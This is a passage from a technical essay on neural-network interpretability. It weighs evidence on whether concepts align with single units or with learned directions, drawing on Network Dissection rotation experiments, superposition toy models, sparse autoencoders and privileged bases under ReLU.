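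Neither criticism undermines the comparison, because units and rotated axes faced the same lenient standard. But the match between units and concepts that rotation destroys was only partial, and the units were never reliable detectors of those concepts.

### The detectors that remain

If a random direction almost never matched a concept, the rotated layer should have had almost no detectors. It had quite a few. In his doctoral thesis, Bau (2021) gives the numbers for conv5 by category:

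| Category | Concepts matched by units | Concepts matched by random axes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 32 | 5 | 16% |
| Textures | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Scenes | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Parts | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Materials | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Colours | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 72 | 18 | 25% |

(A drop from 72 to 18 is 75%, a little less than the 80% in the original paper. A different draw of *Q* could account for that.)

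More than half of the concepts that remain after rotation are textures, the category whose automatic labels human raters accepted least often at conv5. Without textures, the number of concepts falls from 47 to 8, or by 83%. The remaining matches are also weaker. In the examples that Bau shows, the best unit for "grid" has an IoU of 0.13 in the original representation and 0.08 in the rotated one, and the figures for "honeycombed" are the same. The highest IoU among his rotated examples is 0.09, for ball pits, compared with 0.16 for an unrotated road unit.

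The random axes mostly match the same concepts as the units, but more weakly. Of the 18 concepts the random axes match, the units already matched 17, including roads, cars, dogs and wheels. The only new one is "polka-dotted". Under Hypothesis 1, rotation should instead reveal new concepts as it removes old ones.

There are two possible explanations for the remaining detectors. A random axis may happen to give large weights to several units that respond to the same thing, so that it matches a concept only because those units do. Or some patterns, especially repetitive textures, may be so easy to match that many directions in any convolutional layer would pass the cut-off for them. The second explanation partly supports Hypothesis 1, at least for textures. It also implies that some of the original 72 detectors don't depend on alignment with the unit axes, because an easy pattern would have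 matched some axis anyway. The number of concepts that do depend on the unit axes is therefore closer to 54 than to 72.

Bau uses the experiment to reject a "dense distributed code", in which single neurons are "undistinguished members" of a population and any combination of them would be selective for something. That conclusion is sound for conv5, but the experiment doesn't rule out a code in which each concept uses a few particular units together. Bau and colleagues expected some of this from the start, because earlier work had found that a concept often aligns with a combination of several units.

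### How training shapes the detectors

To test the other half of Hypothesis 2, that learning produces the alignment, Bau and colleagues varied the training.

Zhou and colleagues scored conv5 at many points while AlexNet was learning to classify scenes. Object and part detectors began to emerge after about 10,000 iterations, out of 300,000 in normal training. At 256 images per iteration, the network had by then seen about 2.6 million images, slightly more than one pass through Places205. The layer as a whole did not go through a stage of texture detectors before it acquired object detectors, but single units did change their labels. Two units that first matched roads later switched to cars and aeroplanes. Another matched snowy mountains as early as iteration 2,446.

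The detectors thus appear during training, but this doesn't show when they become aligned with the axes. Finding out would require rotating the layer at each stage of training and checking whether the gap in interpretability between units and random axes widens. If the gap were already there at the start, the alignment would come from the architecture, and training would develop detectors along the axes it favors.

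The starting weights seem to have little effect on how many detectors a network has. Three more AlexNets with different random starting weights, all with about 50.0% accuracy, had similar numbers of total and unique detectors.

The training task matters much more. AlexNets trained on scene labels had more unique detectors than those trained on object labels, possibly because recognising a scene requires recognising several objects in it. Self-supervised networks, which learn without human labels, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. But a network trained to match images with ambient sound had detectors for cars and heads, which are plausible sources of sound.

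Bau and colleagues stress the example of a network that learned to add colour to grey images. It had almost no colour detectors, and they take this as a sign that units represent the concepts a task requires. The example is weak because a network that colours images has to work out colours, so by their reasoning it should have had more colour detectors. The more likely explanation is that its input contained no colour for a unit to respond to.

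Retraining a trained network on a new task gives more direct evidence. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet AlexNet on Places365, 139 of the 256 units at conv5 kept their concepts and 117 changed. A unit for white dogs became a waterfall unit, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which are common in Places365's pasture and corral scenes. Most changes preserved some visual similarity. The old and new concepts had similar shapes in 47 units, similar textures in 31, similar colours in 18 and similar types of object in 13, while only 8 units showed no clear pattern. The new task evidently influenced what the units detected, but what they had detected before limited how they changed.

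Zhou and colleagues also tripled the width of conv5 to 768 units, which produced many more unique detectors at about the same accuracy. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more. If most directions were interpretable, the extra units should have kept matching new concepts until every concept in Broden was covered. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the plateau reflects a limit either on AlexNet's ability to separate concepts or on how many separate concepts help in classifying scenes.

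### Batch normalisation

Two networks can be equally accurate and still differ greatly in their number of detectors. Bau and colleagues showed this with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's activations during training so that their average and spread stay similar from batch to batch. Adding it to every convolutional layer of AlexNet raised accuracy slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but lowered the number of detectors considerably. (Removing dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had a milder effect, with more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.)

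*Network Dissection* conjectures that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations. In a fully whitened layer, every direction has the same spread and no two are correlated, so no axis stands out statistically and the network can easily rotate its axes as it trains. The effect would then resemble the random rotation *Q*. But standard batch normalisation whitens a layer only partly, because it rescales each unit separately and leaves the correlations between units. It also doesn't prevent detectors from forming. ResNet-152 uses it throughout and had the most unique detectors of all the networks tested, though its last convolutional layer has eight times as many units as AlexNet's. Rotating the batch-normalised AlexNet would have tested the conjecture, because a further rotation should make little difference if training had already scrambled the axes.

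A later paper, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), confirms the effect with another measure, class selectivity, which is high when a unit responds much more to one class than to the others. It found substantially lower class selectivity in networks with batch normalisation, although each unit carried more information about the class overall.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) changed selectivity directly, by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises it. In a small ResNet that classified photographs into ten classes, the researchers cut average class selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without any loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a 2% loss. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy. A network can therefore learn the task well without a special basis, so the claim that learning converges to one can only describe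 what ordinary training tends to do. The researchers also checked whether the penalised networks had merely moved their selectivity to mixtures of units. They searched for a basis with high selectivity and found that training had mostly suppressed it there too.

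## The case that concepts lie along learned directions rather than single units

On the third view, training gives each concept a specific direction, usually one that combines several units. Most directions would then be meaningless, contrary to Hypothesis 1, and most meaningful directions would not be units, contrary to Hypothesis 2. The rotation results for conv5 are compatible with this view, because some concept directions could lie close enough to a unit for the unit to pass the lenient cut-off of 0.04, while a random axis would rarely come that close.

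Like *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) argues that concepts lie along learned directions because there are more concepts than units. Combining units can make up part of the shortage. For example, a unit for horses and a unit for stripes can together represent a zebra, and each still has a meaning of its own. Under superposition, where concepts have overlapping directions, a single unit may not have a meaning of its own.

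### Three concepts in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced a network small enough to work through by hand. Its input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for the strength of each concept. The network squeezes them into a smaller number *m* of hidden units and then tries to rebuild the list:

*h* = *Wx*

*y* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is one concept's direction in the hidden layer. To recover a concept's value, the network takes the dot product of the hidden layer's activations with that concept's direction, adds the concept's constant *b*, and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

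Suppose there are two hidden units and three concepts: lamps, faces and grass. We can set *b* to zero and give the concepts directions of length 1, spaced 120° apart: (1, 0) for lamps, (−0.5, 0.87) for faces and (−0.5, −0.87) for grass.

| Concepts in the input | Hidden layer | Read back as lamp, face, grass | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Lamp and face | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
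| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A concept that is active alone is recovered perfectly, because it interferes with the other two only negatively and ReLU removes negative readings. Two concepts active together are recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures this interference with the matrix *W*ᵀ*W*. Its diagonal entries (all 1 here) give each concept's effect on its own reading, and its off-diagonal entries (all −0.5 here) give each concept's effect on the other readings. The off-diagonal entries become substantial when a network compresses many concepts into few units.

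Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how often concepts appear together. Suppose each concept appears independently in a fraction *p* of inputs, always at strength 1. The expected squared error of the arrangement above is then 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. Giving lamps and faces a unit each and always guessing *p* for grass has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). Superposition has the lower error whenever *p* is below 1/3. At *p* = 0.01 its error is about 65 times smaller, because the concepts rarely appear together.

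The networks trained in *Toy Models of Superposition* behaved similarly. They could give the two most important concepts perpendicular directions and leave out the rest, but as concepts became rarer, they represented more concepts than they had dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) adds an intermediate case. A network that represents no more concepts than it has dimensions can make all their directions perpendicular. In the intermediate case, it represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so directions overlap, but it still leaves some concepts out.

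Turning all three directions in the toy network through the same angle doesn't change the angles between them, so the error stays the same. Aligning concepts with units therefore doesn't reduce the error, and in most orientations no concept lies along a unit. Whatever the orientation, labelling each of the two units by the concept it responds to most strongly would identify at most two of the three concepts.

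In the two-dimensional example, every direction lies within 60° of one of the three concepts, so even a random direction would look like a detector. In larger spaces, random directions match concepts much less closely. If 3,200 concept directions point at random in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a random axis typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

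Cunningham and colleagues note that superposition would explain polysemanticity, since a unit that overlaps with several concept directions responds to all of them. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. But the toy network in *Toy Models of Superposition* has concepts only because researchers built them into its data, so the paper's much bolder hypothesis, that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", needs evidence from real networks.

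### Combinations of units in image classifiers

Fong and Vedaldi tested how much better a combination of units detects a concept than the best single unit does. They used Network Dissection's Broden dataset and 0.5% activation level, and worked mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each of 682 concepts with pixel-level labels, they found the unit that marked the concept best on one set of images and measured its IoU on another set. They then trained a combination of units by learning a weight for every unit in the layer. The combination marks a position if the weights of the units active there add up to a positive number.

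In a parallel test with 1,189 concepts, they trained classifiers to decide whether a concept appeared anywhere in an image, using a weighted sum of the units' average activations. The table shows the share of concepts for which the weighted sum did at least as well as the best single unit.

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
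| Detecting the concept in an image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

A combination of units can always put all its weight on the best unit, so with perfect training these figures would be close to 100%. The failures mostly involved concepts with few examples, which led to overfitting, or objects that covered less than 1% of an image on average. The fall from 91.6% to 75.7% therefore doesn't show that a quarter of concepts have their own unit at conv5.

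Combinations of units raised scores by a factor of two to four in networks trained on labels, and by a factor of five to six in self-supervised networks. This suggests that self-supervised networks represent some of the object concepts for which Bau and colleagues found no detectors, but in combinations of units that a unit-by-unit count misses.

Most concepts needed only a small fraction of the layer's units. When Fong and Vedaldi limited the number of conv5 units, scores for marking a concept's pixels peaked at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Detecting a concept in an image took about 15 units for scenes and up to 50 for most other categories. The learned combinations used multiple units but tended to give larger weights to those that did well alone, a correlation that was statistically significant for 82% of concepts at conv5.

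Related concepts had similar weights. The weights for dogs and cats had a cosine similarity of 0.81, and those for wheels and bicycles 0.86. Unit 66 at conv5 responds to sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it detects the torso of a grazing animal. Naming it after one species would be a mistake, but its meaning is coherent. Composition is therefore a better explanation here than superposition, in which unrelated concepts share units for lack of room, as in the toy network.

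The comparison is also biased towards combinations. Training adjusts 256 weights at conv5, while the single-unit method picks one of 256 candidates, so some improvement would be likely even in a layer with no special directions. The pixel-marking scores are also generous because they cover only images that contain the concept, so a combination for dogs isn't penalised for marking patches in pictures without dogs. Because these combinations add up on-or-off values, they aren't strictly directions in representation space.

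The image-level classifiers use directions, but rotating the layer would not affect them because their weights could compensate, as those of AlexNet's later layers did. They therefore show that a concept can be read from the layer along some direction, which would be equally true in any basis, but not that the network uses that direction.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns directions

Fong and Vedaldi needed labelled images to find a direction. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns its dictionary of directions without labels. If *x* is the list of activations in a layer with *n* units, the SAE computes

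*z* = *f*(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

The encoder *E* turns the *n* activations into a much longer list *z* of latent activations. The function *f*, such as ReLU, sets most of them to zero. The decoder *D* then adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation, to give the rebuilt activations *x̂*. The constants *b* and *c* are also learned. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

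‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² is the squared error, ‖*z*‖₁ is the sum of the latent activations, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts.

Each latent therefore has two directions. Its row of *E* determines when it is active, and its column of *D* determines what it contributes when active. A label normally describes when the latent is active, so it depends on the encoder.

Accuracy alone would not favour any particular directions, because latents along the unit axes can rebuild every point if there is one for each end of each axis. The sparsity term does, because it penalises total activation. In the example with two hidden units, the point for faces is (−0.5, 0.87). Rebuilding it from latents along the unit axes takes two latents with a total activation of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37, while a latent that points straight at faces needs an activation of only 1. Over many inputs, the penalty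 moves the dictionary towards the three concept directions.

However, sparsity favors common combinations, which need not be the network's own concepts. If lamps and faces always appeared together, their sum would be a point of length 1. One latent for the pair would then need a total activation of 1, while two separate latents would need 2. The SAE would therefore learn a "lamp and face" direction even if the network had separate ones.

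Later designs control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, and BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs arrange their latents in a hierarchy.

SAEs became popular after two studies in 2023: the one by Cunningham and colleagues described earlier, and *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. Anthropic's summary of the work, which has the same title, presents the latents as "better units of analysis than individual neurons".

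Their higher scores for latents than for units or random directions supported the third view. But a latent is also zero on most inputs, while a coordinate of the residual stream rarely is, and a clear distinction between active and inactive could make a latent easier to describe. Later work used a fairer control, a random direction with a threshold like a latent's.

### Neurons in current language models

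Interest in SAEs grew partly because researchers thought a language model's neurons were useless as units of analysis. Arora and colleagues dispute this, arguing that earlier studies often looked at the wrong coordinates. Each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It computes a long list of activations, one per neuron, and multiplies them by a matrix to produce a shorter list, which it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons with SAEs used the shorter list, where each entry mixes the activations of all the neurons in the layer.

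They tested circuits, which are small sets of components that together account for a behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The athlete that the managers" and measured how strongly it preferred the correct verb form, "like", to "likes". They ranked components by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranking ones, and replaced all the others with their average activations. The circuit is faithful if the preference remains. They also ran the reverse test, replacing only the circuit, which is complete if the preference then disappears.

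Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. Ranking components with integrated gradients, the usual method, still produced somewhat larger circuits for neurons than for SAE latents. Ranking them with RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Results on two Gemma 2 models were similar.

The hundredfold difference resembles the result of the rotation experiment. The MLP's outputs are mixtures of its neurons' activations, and individual components of the outputs are much less useful than individual neurons. The comparison isn't exact, because the matrix that mixes the neurons also reduces the number of coordinates. Still, the difference suggests that MLP neurons are better than an arbitrary set of axes, which Cunningham and colleagues could not have seen in the residual stream.

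Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with large effects on this example and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These formed six groups, including neurons for Texas and neurons for saying the name of a capital. For five of the groups, turning the neurons up or down changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, led the model to name the capital of a different state. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 was usually enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

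These results are evidence that some neurons are meaningful in the causal sense. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by their descriptions, so the example doesn't show how many of the 257 have a clear meaning. A small circuit also doesn't show that each of its neurons represents one concept, because a 200-neuron circuit for the difference between singular and plural is also compatible with a direction spread over many units. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

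Training can make individual neurons match concepts more closely. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for several simple tasks often contained neurons that matched natural concepts. Making the weights sparser also made the models less capable, so ordinary models may mix concepts within neurons because this improves performance.

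### Recovering known features

Even if concepts lie along learned directions, an SAE may not find them. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 feature directions at random in 100 dimensions and built each data point from an average of 20 active features. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

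In the easier version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. But TopK recovered 99.9%, which shows that the data contained enough information and that the other designs failed to use it.

In the more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common ones. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while recovering almost none of the other features.

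Such data can also be rebuilt easily from the wrong directions. As calculated above, a dictionary of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions typically has one with a cosine of 0.34 to any given point. Using it removes 0.34², or about 12%, of the squared length. If we repeat this 20 times, always choosing the best direction for what is left, only about 0.88²⁰ = 8% remains. A real encoder picks all the latents in one step, so it cannot choose as well. But the calculation shows that explaining 71% of the variance is no evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

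These features were independent, while real features are correlated. TopK again did best on a benchmark with structured correlations. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three designs. This advantage did not carry over to a real language model, where partly random versions remained competitive with TopK too.

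### Partly random dictionaries

For language models nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether SAEs do better than versions of themselves with random parts. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 latents, and compared them with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random decoder directions that never change. Training still adjusts the encoder.
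- The soft-frozen decoder starts from random directions, and each may move as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. Training adjusts the encoder freely.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions. Training adjusts the decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active.

In the probing test, the researchers use labelled examples to find the latent that best predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and measure how accurately it does so. In the causal editing test, they take statements such as "Paris is in France" and replace some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

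The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents per token, at layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama.

| Version | Gemma: variance explained | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: variance explained | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance start | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
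| Frozen decoder, uniform start | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results on Gemma as near-ties between the baselines and fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But these scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three measures. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on editing, but 0.66 on probing. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing, but only 0.55 on editing.

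The baseline for each test also matters. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, so the frozen decoder keeps about 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, the soft-frozen decoder 72% and the frozen encoder 62%. On causal editing, an edit that changes nothing should also score about 0.5, because it preserves the other information but fails to make the intended change. A JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder confirmed this on Llama, scoring 0.485 on editing even though it explained none of the variance and probed at chance. Even the fully trained SAEs reach only 0.53 on Llama, so the test barely separates good dictionaries from useless ones there. It does separate them on Gemma's layer 12, where the frozen decoder loses most of the trained SAE's advantage.

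Korznikov and colleagues ran each version three times. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equal.

### What training could still change

In the frozen-decoder model, only the decoder's directions are random. The encoder is fully trained, so each latent can learn when to be active, and both probing and interpretability scores depend on when latents are active. Good scores on those tests are therefore compatible with learned directions, as long as those directions are in the encoder. Causal editing also depends on the decoder, and on Gemma, freezing the decoder hurt causal editing the most.

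The frozen decoder's directions are not entirely random. For the main comparison, Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, so they tend to lie along the directions in which the activations vary most. The baseline therefore reflects some of the data's structure, though not individual concepts. Drawing the directions uniformly is closer to the random directions in Hypothesis 1. On Gemma, this lowers the explained variance from 0.57 to 0.43 but barely changes the probing and editing results, so the covariance is not responsible for the frozen decoder's good probing score.

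For the soft-frozen decoder, the question is how much a cosine limit of 0.8 permits. A direction *d* of length 1 that has moved as far as it can from its start *d*₀ has the form

*d* = 0.8*d*₀ + 0.6*u*

where *u* is any direction of length 1 perpendicular to *d*₀. The squared length splits into 0.64 for the starting direction and 0.36 for the part that training chose. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a dictionary has practically no chance of coming within a cosine of 0.8 of an arbitrary feature. But a latent can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to its start. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can thus resemble a feature about 30 times more closely than a random direction does.

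They also tried stricter limits. At a cosine of 0.95, training controls only about 10% of the squared length, and the editing score falls from 0.73 to 0.68. This small drop seems to favour their view that SAEs can score well with nearly random directions, but a completely frozen decoder with a uniform start scores only 0.56. Removing the last 10% of freedom lowers the score more than twice as much as removing the 26% before it, so even small learned adjustments to the decoder substantially affect editing.

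Their strongest evidence for nearly random dictionaries comes from an ordinary SAE's training run. A tenth of the way through training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their starting directions. Most of the improvement in reconstruction came before the decoder had moved far. These figures don't measure how much the encoder had learned by then.

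### Random directions with a threshold

The frozen encoder is most directly relevant to Hypothesis 1, because each of its latents is active when a token's projection onto a random direction is high enough. It is also the fairer control for the 2023 studies. About 160 of 73,728 latents are active per token, so the average latent is active on 0.2% of tokens, and its label describes the tokens with the highest projections onto a random direction. Network Dissection uses a similar threshold of 0.5%.

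To score interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 200 latents, based on up to 15 of the text sequences that activated it most. Another copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 new sequences would activate the latent. Half of the new sequences activated it, at varying strengths, so guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained BatchTopK latents averaged 0.90. With the frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

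If most directions were interpretable, most of these latents should have scored well. Around 70% scored below 0.7, which is evidence against Hypothesis 1 in the residual stream. The trained SAE's latents scored much higher under the same procedure, which is evidence for learned directions. Still, around 30% of the random directions reached 0.7, which is a large share for directions that were not learned. The study didn't test single units, so we can't tell from it whether they would score higher than random directions.

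The frozen encoder's probing score of 0.64 is weaker support for Hypothesis 1 than it looks, because the researchers selected the best latent for each concept from tens of thousands. As they note, some latents in a dictionary that large will correlate with a concept by chance. The score therefore reflects the best random directions rather than the typical ones that Hypothesis 1 is about.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a related problem, which is that SAEs often get similar scores whether the network they are trained on has learned weights or random ones. High scores alone therefore can't show that an SAE's dictionary contains the directions a network has learned.

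When a trained dictionary and a partly random one get nearly the same score, the test may be too imprecise to tell them apart. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, the collection of tests from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing methods. He checked how much scores vary between repeated runs on the same SAE, how well they track the truth on artificial data, and whether they separate SAEs at different stages of training. Two of the measures, which Korznikov and colleagues did not use for their main comparison, did so badly that he advises against using them. The others were noisier and less able to separate SAEs than their wide use suggests.

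## Whether the activation function makes single units special

Single units were much more interpretable than random axes in AlexNet's conv5, but in a language model's residual stream they were no more interpretable than random directions. This may be because conv5 applies an activation function to each unit separately, while the residual stream has no activation function.

*Toy Models of Superposition* calls a basis privileged if something in the network makes concepts more likely to align with its axes. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language models, have no such basis. A researcher can still find a meaningful direction in them, for example by subtracting the embedding for "woman" from the embedding for "man", but has no reason to expect any single number in the list to mean something by itself.

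### Rotations that the next layer can undo

As shown earlier, a layer's weights can be adjusted to undo a rotation of its input. In a network without activation functions, this is possible at every layer, as Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) point out in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. A unit could then measure any direction without affecting what the network computes.

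Now put an activation function σ between two layers. The second layer receives σ(*h*), where *h* is the list of weighted sums from the first layer. If we apply a rotation *O* to *h* first, it receives σ(*Oh*) instead, and it can compensate only if some matrix turns one into the other for every input. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of transformations with this property the intertwiner group of σ. An invertible matrix *A* belongs to the group if there is an invertible matrix *B* such that

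σ(*Ah*) = *B*σ(*h*) for every *h*

Without an activation function, the group contains every invertible matrix. For ReLU, it contains only matrices that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. For example, let *A* turn (*h*₁, *h*₂) into (*h*₂, 2*h*₁). Because ReLU(2*h*₁) equals 2ReLU(*h*₁), applying *A* before ReLU gives the same result as applying it after.

A 45° rotation turns (*h*₁, *h*₂) into ((*h*₁ − *h*₂) ÷ √2, (*h*₁ + *h*₂) ÷ √2). One input is enough to show that it isn't in the group:

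| Order of steps | Start | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate, then ReLU | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0) |
| ReLU, then any matrix *B* | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

No matrix can turn (0, 0) into (0.71, 0), so the next layer cannot undo the rotation.

The same reasoning excludes every other mixture. Suppose one new axis computes *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂, where both weights are nonzero. If we hold one unit at a positive value and vary the other among negative values, ReLU(*h*) stays the same, and so does *B*ReLU(*h*). But whatever the signs of the weights, we can choose which unit to vary so that the mixture stays positive as it changes, and then its ReLU changes too. Each new axis can therefore depend on only one unit. The weight on that unit must be positive, because ReLU(−*h*₁) varies exactly where ReLU(*h*₁) stays at zero.

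Godfrey and colleagues work out the group for other activation functions. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, permits only renumbering the units. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, permits the same transformations as ReLU. They also prove that ReLU's group singles out the unit axes, in the sense that any finite set of rays from the origin that the whole group preserves must lie along them.

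This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that AlexNet classified scenes just as well after a random rotation, because they inserted the rotation *after* conv5's activation function, where the next layer can absorb it. Godfrey and colleagues tested rotations *before* the activation function in a five-layer network that classified CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with about 87% accuracy. They transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random members of ReLU's group did.

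Brown and colleagues applied random rotations to one layer after another in a similar network with 92% accuracy, each time retraining only the layers above. The retrained layers could not recover the lost accuracy, and error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. Features that are useful along one set of axes can evidently become useless when ReLU is applied along another.

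None of this shows that a *concept* lies on a unit's axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that even when a privileged basis exists, features often don't align with it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) introduces a tool for detecting whether activations cluster around such axes, and allows that they may instead avoid them.

### Removing the activation function

If the activation function caused AlexNet's result, the effect of rotation should disappear in a layer without one. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on three networks trained on ImageNet. The first was a standard ResNet-50, in which each block computes an update, adds it to the block's input and applies ReLU to the sum. The second was a ResNet-50 that they trained without this final ReLU. It still reached 76.1% accuracy. The third was ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network that also has no activation function after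 the sum.

They rotated the blocks' outputs by increasing amounts, as Bau and colleagues had done with conv5, and scored the axes with Network Dissection. The share of axes that qualified as concept detectors fell in the standard ResNet-50, stayed level in the modified ResNet-50 and rose in ConvNeXt. They show the size of these changes only in graphs. Because the score was the share of qualifying axes rather than the number of different concepts, the fall in the standard network can't be due to several axes detecting the same concept, which might have explained part of the drop in AlexNet.

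The comparison between the two ResNet-50s is the most informative, because they differ mainly in the ReLU. The result is consistent with the symmetry argument, but the two networks without the final activation function had far fewer concept detectors in any basis. That makes the flat curve less convincing, since a low count can't fall as far. It also suggests that removing the ReLU changed more than whether single units are special. If that were the only change, the two ResNet-50s should have similar counts once both are fully rotated. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a unit without ReLU can represent a concept by a strongly negative activation, and Network Dissection checks only the positive end of the range.

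The rise in ConvNeXt is harder to explain, because symmetry implies that unit axes will be no better than random ones, not that they will be worse. The reason may be duplication. If a few strong directions account for most of the variation in a layer, a rotation spreads them over all the axes, and many axes can then qualify as detectors of the same few concepts. Godfrey and colleagues found a similar rise, which they called surprising, in a convolutional layer inside the blocks of the modified ResNet-50.

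Despite these problems, the results show that units can be special in one layer and ordinary in the next, even within a single network, so asking whether units are special in neural networks is too broad. In a transformer, the MLP neurons have an activation function and the residual stream has none. This fits the finding by Arora and colleagues that circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. Hypothesis 2 is thus more plausible for layers like conv5 and the MLP neurons, and Hypothesis 1 is more plausible for residual streams. But the modified ResNet-50 supports only half of Hypothesis 1. Its units were no better than random axes, but few axes of either kind were interpretable, whereas Hypothesis 1 says that most directions are.

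### Why training would put concepts on the axes

An activation function makes the unit axes different from other directions, but something else has to make concepts align with them. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) gives one possible reason. It considers units that together encode several factors linearly, can't have negative activations, and must vary enough to carry the information. It proves that when such units have the lowest possible average squared activation, each responds to at most one factor.

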